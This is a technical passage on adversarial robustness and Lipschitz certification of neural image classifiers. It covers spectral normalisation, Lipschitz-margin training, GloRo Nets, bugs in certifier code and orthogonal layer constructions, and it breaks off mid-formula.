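Adversarially trained networks often resist attacks on their training images much better than attacks on test images. Farnia and colleagues tested whether spectral normalisation narrows this gap. They ran 42 combinations of dataset, architecture and training method on CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN, and chose the cap β for each using 500 held-out images. For adversarial training, they used three attacks: a one-step l2 version of FGSM, a 15-step l2 version of PGD, and Wasserstein risk minimisation (WRM), which replaces the limit on the perturbation with a penalty on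 its squared length.

The most detailed results are for AlexNet on CIFAR-10. With the one-step attack, normalisation lowered accuracy on attacked training images from 98% to 93% and raised it on attacked test images from 54% to 63%, shrinking the gap from 44 percentage points to 30. Test accuracy rose by 11 points with the 15-step attack and by 4 with WRM. With ordinary training and no attack, test accuracy stayed at 79%. Almost all the other combinations also improved.

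Spectral normalisation alone also made AlexNet more robust to all three attacks, but less so than adversarial training did. Combining the two made it the most robust. Spectral normalisation made random labels much harder to memorise, whereas adversarial training only slightly delayed memorisation.

The perturbation norm was 5% of the average image norm, a signal-to-noise ratio of 26 dB, so the perturbations were larger than any in the main Parseval experiments. Farnia and colleagues give the perturbation norm as 2.44, which implies an average image norm of about 49. That is far too high for photographs with pixel values between 0 and 1, so the 2.44 is not comparable with the usual l2 limit of 0.5.

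None of the networks in the main comparison used weight decay, dropout or batch normalisation, so the gains are relative to no regularisation, and other methods that limit overfitting might produce part of them. The experiments also predate AutoAttack. Still, a 9-point rise in test accuracy and a 5-point fall in training accuracy are what one would expect if the norms limit overfitting to the attacked training images.

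### Adversarial training as a penalty on the Jacobian

Under some conditions, adversarial training penalises the spectral norm of the Jacobian at each training image, rather than that of the weights. If a perturbation δ to an image x is too small to switch any ReLU on or off, it changes the logits by exactly Jδ, where J is the Jacobian at x. An attacker who maximises the l2 length of this change, with δ limited to l2 length ε, can change the logits by at most ε times the spectral norm of J.

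PGD finds the perturbation δ that changes the logits most by power iteration. The forward pass computes Jδ, the backward pass multiplies the result by Jᵀ, and projection rescales the perturbation to length ε. If the step size is large enough to make the previous perturbation negligible, this is the same calculation as in the 2 by 2 example, with J in place of W. Training the network to reduce the change in its logits then penalises the spectral norm of J.

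Unlike a penalty on each layer, this accounts for how the layers interact, but it acts only near the training images and gives no bound elsewhere.

In practice the equivalence is approximate, because perturbations of the usual sizes switch many ReLUs on or off and because the attacker normally raises the cross-entropy loss. The backward pass for this loss starts from the difference between the predicted probabilities and the correct label. The attack therefore moves the input in a direction that tends to change the predicted class, which may not be the direction the network amplifies most.

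The comparison with power iteration also suggests why training on one-step attacks protects poorly against iterative ones. A one-step attack makes a single backward pass. If the example matrix is the Jacobian and the loss gradient points along the first logit, that pass gives the direction (1, 0), which the matrix stretches by 5. An iterative attack can find the direction that the matrix stretches by 6.71.

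### Does shrinking the weights shrink the margins?

In *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks*, Mafi, Jafarpour and Pirani (2026) argue that a spectral penalty cannot make a network more robust. Graph neural networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers linked by citations, by repeatedly mixing each node's features with those of its neighbours. Without the nonlinear functions, the weight matrices combine into a single matrix W, and the damage from the worst perturbation is proportional to the spectral norm of W.

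Shrinking W reduces the differences between the logits as much as it reduces the effect of an adversarial perturbation, so Mafi and colleagues conclude that penalising the spectral norm of W merely rescales the logits.

The calculation is correct for rescaling a finished network, but training with a penalty also has to keep the classification loss low. For example, suppose a linear classifier without a bias has to separate a positive point at (2, 1) from a negative one at (−2, −1), and the norm of its weight vector w is limited to 0.5. With w = (0.3, 0.4), both points score 1 on the correct side, the logistic loss is 0.31 per point and the l2 margin is 2. With w = (0.447, 0.224), the score is 1.118, the loss is 0.28 and the margin is 2.24. Because the limit stops training from lowering the loss by lengthening w, training has to turn w towards the wider margin. The SVM's regulariser works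 in the same way, so the objection would apply to it too.

In a layer with several outputs, the gradient of the spectral norm penalty lowers only the largest singular value, so the penalty does not rescale the matrix uniformly. This raises the ratio of margin to amplification if the class differences depend mainly on other directions, but the margins shrink too if the differences depend on the direction of the largest singular value.

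*Optimising Network Architectures for Provable Adversarial Robustness* (Gouk and Hospedales, 2020) penalises the product of the layers' spectral norms and counts an image as safe only if its logit margin exceeds √2 times that product times the size of the perturbation. Rescaling the weights of a network without biases does not affect this test, because the margin and the product change by the same factor. For an 11-layer VGG network on CIFAR-10, the penalty lowered the upper bound on the error rate at an l2 perturbation size of 4/255 from 100% to 53.66%, but raised the error on unperturbed images from 14.50% to 17.64%. On SVHN, the bound fell from 100% to 21.48%.

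The penalty must therefore have enlarged the margins relative to the product of the norms. Some of this improvement may have come from the product becoming a tighter bound rather than from the network becoming harder to fool. The perturbations were also tiny, at 4/255. With a separate subnetwork for each class, Gouk and Hospedales lowered the CIFAR-10 bound further, to 48.53%.

The objection does hold when another part of the network, such as batch normalisation or an unpenalised last layer, can undo the penalty. The penalised norms can then fall without changing the decision boundary.

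Mafi and colleagues propose instead to penalise how much the network's output changes under the worst perturbation of the simplified model. On Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers, the penalty raised accuracy under that attack from 16.0% to 41.3% and lowered ordinary accuracy only from 82.7% to 82.2%. On PubMed, a larger citation network, accuracy under attack rose only from 40.6% to 42.6%. They did not test the defence against attacks designed to get around it.

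Their own objection also applies to this penalty. Shrinking all the weights makes the predicted probabilities nearly uniform, so a perturbation hardly changes them and the penalty almost vanishes. Only the classification loss prevents this, as it does with a spectral penalty. The gain on Cora therefore suggests that a penalty can help even when shrinking the weights could satisfy it.

### Capping the updates with Muon

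Muon, an optimiser from 2024, limits the spectral norm of each weight update rather than the norm of the weights themselves. It replaces each layer's accumulated gradient with an approximation of the nearest matrix whose singular values are all 1. The iteration that underlies the Parseval update can compute this approximation. With a learning rate η, each step can raise a layer's spectral norm by at most slightly more than η.

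*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) derives a ceiling on each layer's spectral norm under Muon. Each update adds at most about η, the learning rate, to the norm, while weight decay of strength λ multiplies it by 1 − ηλ. The two effects balance at a norm of about 1/λ. With the paper's λ of 0.0005 and an allowance for approximation error, the ceiling is about 2,200 per layer. The largest measured norms were between about 1 and 55, both for Muon and for two optimisers without this ceiling, so the ceiling was far too high to explain any difference in robustness.

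The table compares Muon with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual choice for adversarial training, and AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay. It gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under l-infinity attacks of size 8/255, for networks trained against such attacks.

| Network | SGD | AdamW | Muon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-layer residual network | 45.81% | 39.64% | 43.86% |
| 34-layer wide residual network | 44.11% | 42.47% | 46.71% |
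| The same, twice as wide | 41.12% | 42.59% | 46.58% |
| ViT-B, a transformer | 30.97% | 12.12% | 30.36% |
| ViT-L, a larger transformer | 34.26% | 12.85% | 31.79% |

Muon outperformed AdamW on every network, but outperformed SGD only on the two wide residual networks. SGD was also ahead on ImageNet, in a test on 2,000 images with networks trained against both l-infinity and l1 attacks. SGD's accuracy under l-infinity attack was 22.22%, compared with 19.04% for Muon and 7.62% for AdamW. Yan, Huang and colleagues suspect that Muon needs more careful tuning at that scale.

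Muon's lead on the wide networks may be partly due to a weak baseline. SGD did worse as the residual networks grew, which is unusual. In the DyART comparison, ordinary adversarial training of a smaller wide residual network reached 53.20% under AutoAttack, well above all three optimisers here. It is also unclear which attack produced the figures for the 34-layer network, because the paper reports them once as results of APGD, its default attack, and once as AutoAttack results. The Muon network scored 49.41% under a 100-step PGD attack, so the attack that produced the 46.71% was stronger.

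The measured norms did not predict robustness. On the 18-layer network, AdamW produced the smallest spectral norms of the three optimisers and the lowest accuracy under attack. Yan, Huang and colleagues suggest that the balance between singular values matters more than their size. The ratio of the largest singular value to the smallest, averaged over the layers, stayed near 5 with Muon and was similar with SGD, but rose to about 50 with AdamW. This evidence comes from three optimisers on a single architecture, and the optimisers differ in much besides that ratio.

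## Lipschitz-margin training and its certificates

A large logit margin and a small Lipschitz constant together guarantee that the prediction cannot change within a certain distance of the input. In 2018, Tsuzuku and colleagues based a training method on the ratio of the two, so that training has to improve both together.

### The certificate and its proof

Suppose a network has Lipschitz constant L in the l2 norm and predicts class y for an image. A perturbation δ changes the logits by some vector v, whose l2 length is at most L‖δ‖₂. The lead of class y over a rival class j changes by v_y − v_j. This is the inner product of v with a vector that has 1 in position y, −1 in position j and zeros elsewhere, and whose length is √2. An inner product never exceeds the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so

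|v_y − v_j| ≤ √2 · L · ‖δ‖₂

Class j cannot overtake y unless this change is at least as large as y's lead. For a correctly classified image, the smallest lead over any rival is the logit margin, so the prediction cannot change within

certified radius = logit margin / (√2 · L)

With a logit margin of 1.2 and L = 1, the certified radius is about 0.85. The smallest logit change that closes the gap lowers the top logit by 0.6 and raises the rival's by 0.6. This change has l2 length 0.85, and in a 1-Lipschitz network, producing it requires an input perturbation at least that long. With L = 100 and the same margin, the certified radius is only 0.0085, slightly more than a change of two steps out of 255 in one colour value. Multiplying all the logits by ten changes neither radius, because the margin and L both grow tenfold.

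The certified radius can be larger if the last layer is handled separately. Let w_y and w_j be the last layer's weight vectors for classes y and j, and L′ the Lipschitz constant of everything before that layer. A perturbation δ then changes the margin between y and j by at most L′‖w_y − w_j‖₂‖δ‖₂. If the two vectors are (3, 0) and (3, 1), their difference has length 1, while √2 times the layer's spectral norm is 6.08. With L′ = 1, a margin of 1.2 certifies a radius of 1.2 using the difference and 0.20 using the spectral norm. Tsuzuku and colleagues used this tighter bound, based on the difference, in their experiments.

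Brau and colleagues compared two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary 56-layer residual network, ResNet-56, had a logit margin of 10.2, but the margin fell to zero within a distance of about 0.07, so the network's Lipschitz constant must be at least about 100. A 1-Lipschitz network had a certified radius of about 0.24, which requires a logit margin of only 0.34. Although this is a single image, the comparison is sound because a perturbation of length 0.07 succeeded against the ordinary network, while no perturbation shorter than 0.24 can succeed against the 1-Lipschitz network.

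### Using the slope near the image

A network may be steep in some places and nearly flat around the images it has to classify. Hein and Andriushchenko (2017), in *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation*, derived a guarantee that depends only on the slope near the image. For a smooth network and a perturbation measured in the lp norm, the prediction cannot change within

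max over R of min( R, min over j ≠ y of (f_y(x) − f_j(x)) / S_j(R) )

where S_j(R) is the largest value of ‖∇f_y − ∇f_j‖q at any point within distance R of x, and q marks the dual norm. The proof follows a straight path from x to the perturbed input. Each small step along it changes the lead of y over j by at most the step's length times S_j(R), as long as the path stays within R. The guarantee therefore cannot exceed R. A larger R allows a longer path but may include steeper places, so one searches for the best value.

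The local certificate is the linearised margin from an earlier section, with the slope at x replaced by the largest slope nearby. In that section's example, the score difference was 1 − x² and the input was 0.5, so the linearised estimate was 0.75, but the boundary is only 0.5 away. Within distance R of the input, the slope is at most 1 + 2R. Setting 0.75/(1 + 2R) equal to R gives a guarantee of 0.41, which is correct but somewhat smaller than the true distance. The global certificate would be zero because the slope of x² has no upper limit. For a linear classifier, the slope is the same everywhere, so the guarantee equals the exact margin.

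S_j(R) is hard to compute. Hein and Andriushchenko bounded it for Gaussian kernel classifiers and for networks with one hidden layer, and noted that the computation grows rapidly with depth. In their networks, the local guarantee was on average between 1.4 and about 8 times as large as one based on a global constant, depending on the dataset and the training method. They concluded that global constants would be too coarse for deep networks.

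They also proposed a penalty on the squared gradient differences at the training images, similar to the Jacobian penalty of Sokolić and colleagues. The penalty improved the guarantees on MNIST, but not clearly on CIFAR-10. They could not compute a guarantee for a 32-layer residual network, but with the penalty, the perturbations needed to fool it were two to three times as large as with weight decay or dropout. The penalty also made training ten times slower.

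Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, answered the objection to global constants with a theorem. For any finite set of images that a classifier certifies at radius ε using local constants, another classifier makes the same predictions on those images and certifies them all at the same radius using its global constant. Because every image in the set has a certified radius of ε, two images with different labels must be more than 2ε apart. The new classifier copies the label of the nearest image in the set, and its score is the distance to the resulting boundary. That score has a Lipschitz constant of 1 and exceeds ε at every image in the set.

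A global Lipschitz constant is therefore no obstacle in principle if training can shape the whole network. However, the theorem does not show that training finds such a network, or that the product of the layers' norms is close to the network's true Lipschitz constant. Leino and colleagues acknowledge both gaps.

### Training with a handicap

To certify an image at radius c, the correct class needs a lead of √2cL. Lipschitz-margin training, the method of Tsuzuku and colleagues, gives every wrong class that amount before computing the loss:

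1. Run the network on the image to get its logits.
2. Estimate L from the norms of the layers.
3. Add √2cL to every logit except the correct one.
4. Apply softmax and cross-entropy as usual, and update the weights, including through their effect on L.

Suppose the logits are 2.0 for "cat", the correct class, and 0.8 for "dog", and that c = 0.5. If L = 1, the handicap is 0.71. "Cat" still wins, but its probability falls from 77% to 62%. If L = 100, the handicap is 70.7, "dog" wins and the loss is about 69.5. Scaling up the logits does not help, because the handicap grows with them. To reduce the loss, the network has to increase its lead relative to L, a pressure that Parseval training lacks.

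The calculation adds little computation to training, since one round of power iteration per step gives the norms and takes about as much work as one more image in the batch. The estimate of L also includes batch normalisation, which can otherwise undo a constraint on the weights. Training was more stable when Tsuzuku and colleagues raised c gradually over the first five epochs and reduced the handicap whenever it exceeded the image's current lead. Misclassified images therefore get no handicap. The choice of c still matters, because if c is extremely large, the best the network can do is give the same answer for every input.

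The first test used a small network on 784-pixel images. Lipschitz-margin training raised the median certified radius to 1.02, from 0.012 with ordinary training. The new radius is larger than the perturbation of 0.97 that the DeepFool attack typically needed to fool the ordinary network. A radius above 1 also rules out any attack that changes only one pixel.

Most of the improvement in the certificates came from a tighter bound. The calculated bound on L was about 40 times the largest slope found by sampling in the ordinary network, but only 1.4 times the largest sampled slope after Lipschitz-margin training. The guarantee is much weaker in the l-infinity norm, where an l2 radius of 1.02 corresponds to a radius of 0.036. Another method had certified more than 94% of examples at an l-infinity radius of 0.1 with the same architecture, though it used far more computation.

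The second test used the 16-layer wide residual network described in the section on Parseval networks, trained on SVHN. Under the Carlini–Wagner attack with perturbations of l2 norm 0.5, accuracy was 55.11% with Lipschitz-margin training and less than 21% with weight decay, Parseval training or a spectral norm penalty. On unperturbed images, Lipschitz-margin training gave 96.38% accuracy, about two percentage points lower than weight decay.

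The median certified radius for this network was only a little above 0.029, although the attack failed on more than half of the images at a radius of 0.5. Part of this gap may be due to a weak attack, which ran for 100 steps without restarts, but the product of norms over 16 layers is probably also a loose bound. A modified network with a larger c raised the median above 0.08, but its ordinary accuracy fell to 86%.

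### How losses spend a limited margin

In a network with a fixed Lipschitz constant, images compete for margin. Suppose the network correctly classifies x as "cat" and x′ as "dog", and the two images are a distance D apart. The margin at x is at most the lead of "cat" over "dog" there, and the margin at x′ is at most the lead of "dog" over "cat". Between the two images, the difference between these logits changes by at most √2LD, so

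margin at x + margin at x′ ≤ √2 · L · D

With L = 1 and D = 1, both margins can be 0.7, or one can be 1.2 and the other 0.2, but they cannot both be 1. Either split certifies both images at a radius of 36/255, which requires a margin of 0.2. Only the equal split certifies both at a radius of 0.4, which requires a margin of 0.57. Brau and colleagues describe the losses for training these networks as policies for allocating a fixed margin budget.

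The hinge loss, max(0, √2Lε − margin), is positive until an image is certified at ε and zero afterwards, as in an SVM. The cross-entropy version is smoother and has two parameters, an offset m, typically √2Lε, and a temperature t. It subtracts m from the correct logit, divides all the logits by t, and multiplies the resulting cross-entropy by t. With t = 1, this is the handicap of Tsuzuku and colleagues, since subtracting m from one logit has the same effect on softmax as adding it to all the others.

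The temperature determines how much the loss still rewards images that are already certified. With two classes and an offset of 0.2, the reward per unit of additional margin is:

| Logit margin | Hinge loss | Cross-entropy, t = 1 | Cross-entropy, t = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.73 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.0003 |

As the temperature t approaches zero, the cross-entropy version becomes the hinge loss. At a high temperature, training keeps enlarging margins that already meet the target. According to Brau and colleagues, this raises certified accuracy at large radii but loses more accuracy on unperturbed images.

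Leino and colleagues' GloRo Nets add an extra class, ⊥, for inputs that the network cannot certify. In the simplest form, its score is the highest rival logit plus √2Lε, so ⊥ scores highest exactly when the certificate at ε fails. Since ⊥ is never the correct label, ordinary cross-entropy penalises every image that is misclassified or uncertified. A variant modelled on TRADES separates accuracy from certification by applying cross-entropy to the original logits and adding a penalty on the difference between the predicted probabilities with and without ⊥.

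After training, the network can also output ⊥ to abstain. If it abstains wherever it cannot certify a radius of ε/2, any two inputs within ε of each other receive the same label unless it abstains on at least one of them. This holds for all possible inputs, not just those near the test images.

On CIFAR-10 at a perturbation radius of 36/255, a GloRo Net's accuracy was 77.0% on unperturbed images, 69.2% under PGD and 58.4% with a certificate. The best earlier method with a deterministic guarantee had certified 51.3%. Leino and colleagues calculated an upper bound of 15.8 on the network's Lipschitz constant, and their search for a lower bound reached 11.0, so the upper bound was at most 1.44 times the true value. This is good evidence that global constants are not too coarse for deep networks, provided that training keeps them small.

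Randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy copies of each image, certified more images (64.2%), but its guarantee holds only with high probability. It also took about ten hours to certify the test set, compared with 0.4 seconds for the GloRo Net.

Two later losses apply the margin more selectively. EMMA (2023) sets the offset for each image according to its runner-up class, so it requires the full radius against that class instead of against all classes equally. Logit annealing (2025) weakens the reward for images whose margins are well above the target. It has the same aim as the hinge threshold in MMA training.

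### When the certificate is wrong

The proof guarantees the radius only if L is at least the true Lipschitz constant and the software applies the formula correctly. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, found three flaws in the reference code for GloRo Nets:

- **Small weights:** An error in how the code rescaled vectors during power iteration made it report constants that were far too small for layers with small weights.
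- **Equal logits:** The code certified any output whose logits were all equal, at every radius. Such an input lies exactly on the decision boundary, so its true radius is zero.
- **Rounding:** For extremely small weights, floating-point arithmetic rounded the constant down to zero.

To exploit the first flaw, Tobler and colleagues trained an ordinary MNIST network, then repeatedly halved the weights in its second-to-last layer and doubled those in its last. This hardly changes what the network computes, but the code eventually reported that 98.42% of the test images were correctly classified and certified at an l2 radius of 1.58. Attacks within that radius succeeded on 8,682 of the certified images. An attacker could therefore publish a fragile network that passes as robust. To exploit the second flaw, they used gradient descent and found inputs that made every logit zero in MNIST, Fashion-MNIST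 (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10 networks.

Even when implemented correctly, power iteration can underestimate a layer's norm, which makes the certified radius too large. It estimates the norm by how much the layer stretches one particular vector, and no vector stretches by more than the true norm, so the estimate is either exact or too low. In the previous section's example, the first estimate was 6.403 and the true norm was 6.708. If ten layers all had errors of that size, the certified radius would be 59% too large. With a starting vector of (1, −1), the estimate would stay at 2.236 in exact arithmetic, no matter how many iterations were run.

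Leino and colleagues knew that their estimates during training might not be upper bounds. They argued that this does no harm if the final certificate uses a true upper bound, and they ran power iteration to convergence after training. However, the converged estimate can still be slightly too low. Tsuzuku and colleagues had already described a correction that adds an error term calculated from the last two iterations. For a single random start, their theorem guarantees only about a 20% chance that the corrected value is an upper bound. Taking the largest corrected value from 128 random starts reduces the chance of failure to less than one in a trillion.

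Tobler and colleagues instead used Gram iteration, which approaches the spectral norm from above. It repeatedly replaces the matrix M with MᵀM, which squares every singular value. Taking the square root of the Frobenius norm n times after n rounds gives an upper bound on the spectral norm of M, because the Frobenius norm is never less than the largest singular value. The bound tightens with each round because repeated squaring makes the other singular values negligible by comparison. For the same example, the successive bounds are 7.071, 6.729 and 6.7083, and the true norm is 6.7082.

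They wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language that checks proofs about the code. It uses exact fractions instead of floating-point numbers, and where it truncates a matrix to save time, it adds a bound on the error to the result. The table gives the share of test images that are both correctly classified and certified.

| Dataset | l2 radius | Verified certifier | Shortfall against the GloRo code |
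|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.25 | 79.54% | 0.03 points |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 35.95% | 0.22 points |

On an MNIST network with eight hidden layers, the two certifiers differed by 0.01 points. The flaws therefore hardly inflated the results for these normally trained networks and mattered mainly when someone chose the weights or inputs to exploit them.

The verified certifier handles only fully connected ReLU networks without biases, which explains the low CIFAR-10 figure, because the network's ordinary accuracy was 57.7%. Calculating the network's Lipschitz bounds took hours, but certifying each output afterwards took about 8 milliseconds. The proof also assumes that the network's own arithmetic is exact, so some rounding problems remain.

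### Detecting attacks on existing networks

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, October 2026) uses the same inequality to detect attacks. A successfully attacked image lies within ε of a clean image with a different predicted class, so their margins add up to at most √2Lε. Since the clean image's margin cannot be negative, the attacked image's margin is also at most √2Lε. A detector that rejects every input with a margin this small catches every successful attack within ε, however the attacker produced it.

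When L is known, the detector refuses exactly the inputs that have no certificate at ε, as a GloRo Net does. It also refuses clean images. On a 1-Lipschitz CIFAR-10 network, it refused 10.5% of them at ε = 0.1 and 58.5% at ε = 0.5. Zhang and colleagues report that a detector based on the same network's certified radii refused more, for instance 59.0% instead of 31.5% at ε = 0.3. The two rules are identical when they use the same constant, so the difference presumably comes from different constants and not from a stronger inequality.

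For ordinary pre-trained networks, the true L is unknown and the available bounds are useless. The simpler of their two detectors estimates it by running PGD on the incoming image z to get a second image z′ within ε. It measures the margin q of z's predicted class at both points and calculates

L′ = (q(z) − q(z′)) / (√2 · ε)

The detector then refuses the input if q(z) + q(z′) ≤ √2L′ε. Substituting L′ turns the right-hand side into q(z) − q(z′), so the estimated constant cancels and the condition reduces to q(z′) ≤ 0. The detector therefore refuses an input exactly when its own attack can change the predicted class within ε.

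On a standard CIFAR-10 network, the detector caught every successful attack in the main tests, since an attacked image is by definition within ε of an image with another class. But many clean images are also that close to the boundary, so it rejected 15.3% of clean images at ε = 0.05, 29.5% at 0.1 and 92.7% at 0.5.

Zhang and colleagues also report that, for this network and detector, they caught between 63% and 83% of the attacks with a formal certificate. The certificate requires L′ to be large enough for each pair of clean and attacked images. A defender who sees only the attacked image cannot check this, and so cannot use the experiment's percentage to certify any individual decision in deployment.

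Their second detector also searches for a nearby point with a larger margin, and gave similar results on this network. Larger margins made the detector much more usable. Adversarially training the network cut the share of clean images the detector rejected at ε = 0.5 from 93.6% to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of the PGD attacks.

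## Layers built to be exactly 1-Lipschitz

Parseval training pushes each layer's singular values towards 1 but does not guarantee they reach it. Later methods build layers that are 1-Lipschitz whatever values training gives their parameters, so the logit margin alone determines a certified radius. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a network made mostly of such layers and trained without extra data. It achieved a certified accuracy of 70.6% on CIFAR-10 test images at an l2 radius of 36/255. The network classified 81.6% of unperturbed images correctly, while ordinary networks exceed 95%. Researchers disagree about how much of this shortfall the constraint causes.

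### ReLU and the absolute value

Limiting every layer to a norm of 1 is stricter than limiting the network as a whole. In *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) accepted that a small Lipschitz constant can make a network robust, but objected to computing it layer by layer.

The absolute value |x| shows the problem. Its slope is 1 or −1 everywhere except at zero, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. A ReLU network can compute it as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). The first layer maps x to (x, −x), and the second adds the two ReLU outputs. Each layer has norm √2, so the product bound is 2, and every certified radius is half what the true constant would give.

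Suppose hidden neuron j has input weight wⱼ and output weight vⱼ, and the vectors w and v have length at most 1. The slope at any point is the sum of vⱼwⱼ over the neurons that are switched on. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this sum can reach 1 only if v = w, and −1 only if v = −w. The absolute value has both slopes, so no network with such weights can compute it.

Anil and colleagues proved more generally that a network must be linear if its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere, every layer has spectral norm at most 1, and the activation is ReLU or any other increasing 1-Lipschitz function applied to each neuron separately. This limits certificates because the largest radius that can be certified at an input is its distance to the decision boundary, and Brau and colleagues point out that the gradient of this distance has length 1 almost everywhere. The output of a norm-constrained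 ReLU network can therefore equal this distance everywhere only if the boundary is flat.

The difficulty comes from constraining each layer separately. *Lipschitz neural networks are dense in the set of all Lipschitz functions* (2020) proves that networks with one hidden layer can approximate any L-Lipschitz function while remaining L-Lipschitz as a whole. But nobody has an efficient way to enforce a Lipschitz limit on the whole network directly.

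### Sorting activations

ReLU shrinks gradients because it blocks them at every inactive neuron. Anil and colleagues replaced it with GroupSort, which divides a layer's outputs into groups and sorts each group. With groups of two, it turns (a, b) into (max(a, b), min(a, b)), a version called MaxMin or MinMax. Sorting only reorders the numbers, so it preserves the length of every gradient. *Approximating Lipschitz continuous functions with GroupSort neural networks* (2020) notes that GroupSort can also reproduce ReLU, since sorting x and 0 gives max(0, x) as one of the outputs.

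With MaxMin, two layers of norm 1 can compute the absolute value:

1. The first layer turns x into (x/√2, −x/√2).
2. MaxMin turns this into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2).
3. The second layer, with weights (1/√2, −1/√2), returns |x|.

Anil and colleagues proved that GroupSort networks with suitable limits on their weights can approximate any scalar 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region. The proof uses a version of the Stone–Weierstrass theorem that requires a family of 1-Lipschitz functions to have two properties. First, the maximum and minimum of any two members must also belong to the family. Second, for any two inputs x and y and any values a and b that differ by no more than the distance between x and y, some member must equal a at x and b at y. Such a family can match a target function at any two points, and taking maxima and minima combines these matches into a close approximation everywhere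 on the region. Brau and colleagues note that the proof limits the weights in the l-infinity norm and does not carry over immediately to the l2 norm, which most certificates use.

### Residual layers as folds

ReLU can avoid the problem too if it sits inside a suitable residual layer. Murari, Furuya and Schönlieb (2025), in *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets*, studied layers of the form

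x − τ · Wᵀ · ReLU(Wx + b), with 0 ≤ τ ≤ 2/‖W‖₂²

This is the convex potential layer (CPL), which Meunier and colleagues introduced in 2022 with τ at its upper limit. Adding a block's output to its input can normally double the Lipschitz constant, so Parseval networks average the two instead. The term a CPL subtracts pulls inputs together enough to keep the constant at 1.

With a single neuron and the largest τ, the layer folds the space along the hyperplane w·x + b = 0. It leaves inputs unchanged on the side where the neuron is off and reflects inputs on the other side across the hyperplane. As with a sheet of paper, folding never moves two points further apart. If w = (−1, 1) and b = 0, the fold runs along the line where both coordinates are equal, and the layer computes MaxMin, so (1, 3) becomes (3, 1) and (3, 1) stays the same.

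Because these layers can take maxima and minima, Murari and colleagues could use the same Stone–Weierstrass theorem to prove that residual ReLU networks can approximate any scalar 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded region. They also proved that the networks can represent such a function exactly if it consists of finitely many linear pieces. However, the proof requires only that the whole network be 1-Lipschitz and does not limit the norm of its first layer. The theorem therefore does not cover the networks people use in practice, whose first layer has a norm of at most 1. The proof needs the larger norm because the first layer has to compute many linear functions at once, and k of them that point in the same direction give it a norm of √k.

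A second construction removes this gap. It carries a copy of the input through the network and computes the linear functions one at a time, so d inputs need a width of d + 3, and every layer has an explicit limit. Both theorems concern networks with a single output, which is enough for two classes. CIFAR-10 needs ten outputs, and according to Brau and colleagues it is still open whether the results extend to that case.

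### Orthogonal matrices from free parameters

An ordinary gradient step on an orthogonal matrix usually makes it non-orthogonal. Most exact methods avoid this by running gradient descent on an unconstrained matrix θ and computing the layer's weights from θ with a formula that always gives a spectral norm of at most 1. After training, one can usually store the computed weights and discard the formula.

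**The Cayley transform**, which Trockman and Kolter applied to convolutional networks in 2021, turns a skew-symmetric matrix A, for which Aᵀ = −A, into the orthogonal matrix

Q = (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹

Any square θ provides such a matrix as A = θ − θᵀ. In two dimensions, A has rows (0, a) and (−a, 0), with one free number a, and the calculation goes as follows:

- I − A has rows (1, −a) and (a, 1).
- I + A has rows (1, a) and (−a, 1). Its inverse has rows (1, −a) and (a, 1), all divided by 1 + a².
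- Their product Q has rows (1 − a², −2a) and (2a, 1 − a²), all divided by 1 + a².

These entries are the cosine and sine of the angle 2·arctan(a), so Q rotates the plane through that angle. With a = 0.5, its rows are (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), a rotation of about 53 degrees. Q is a rotation for every value of a, so training cannot break the orthogonality constraint, but Q can never be a reflection, and a half turn would need an infinite a. In higher dimensions, Q is still orthogonal because the transpose of I − A is I + A, and these two matrices and their inverses commute, so the factors of QᵀQ cancel to leave I.

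**Skew orthogonal convolution (SOC)** uses the matrix exponential of A instead:

exp(A) = I + A + A²/2! + A³/3! + …

For the same 2 by 2 matrix, this is a rotation in the opposite direction through an angle of a radians. SOC has to truncate the series, using 5 terms in training and 12 afterwards. Lai and colleagues cite a warning by Béthune and colleagues that a truncated series may not be 1-Lipschitz. For a = 1, the largest value that SOC's rescaling of A allows, 5 terms multiply a vector's length by 0.994 and 6 terms by 1.001. With 12 terms the factor differs from 1 by about one part in a billion, so the truncation should hardly affect certificates.

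**Block reflector orthogonal (BRO) layers**, which Lai and colleagues introduced, start from a matrix V with m rows and n columns, where n is less than m:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

W reverses every vector in the column space of V and leaves vectors perpendicular to that space unchanged. With the single column (1, 2), W has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (−0.8, −0.6), so it sends (1, 2) to (−1, −2) and leaves (2, −1) unchanged. If V were square and invertible, W would be −I regardless of training, so V must have fewer columns than rows.

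A single BRO layer cannot produce every orthogonal matrix, and in two dimensions it gives only reflections. But two reflections in a row make a rotation, so this restricts a deep network less than a single layer. BRO's formula needs one exact matrix inversion and no iteration. An earlier method, layer-wise orthogonal training (LOT), uses Newton's method to find the orthogonal matrix closest to V. Lai and colleagues found that, with a common random initialisation, LOT had not reached an orthogonal matrix after 50 iterations.

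### Rescaling without orthogonality

A layer can also be 1-Lipschitz without being orthogonal. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, rescale each column of a free matrix P. Their almost-orthogonal Lipschitz (AOL) layer divides column i by the square root of

Σⱼ |PᵀP|ᵢⱼ

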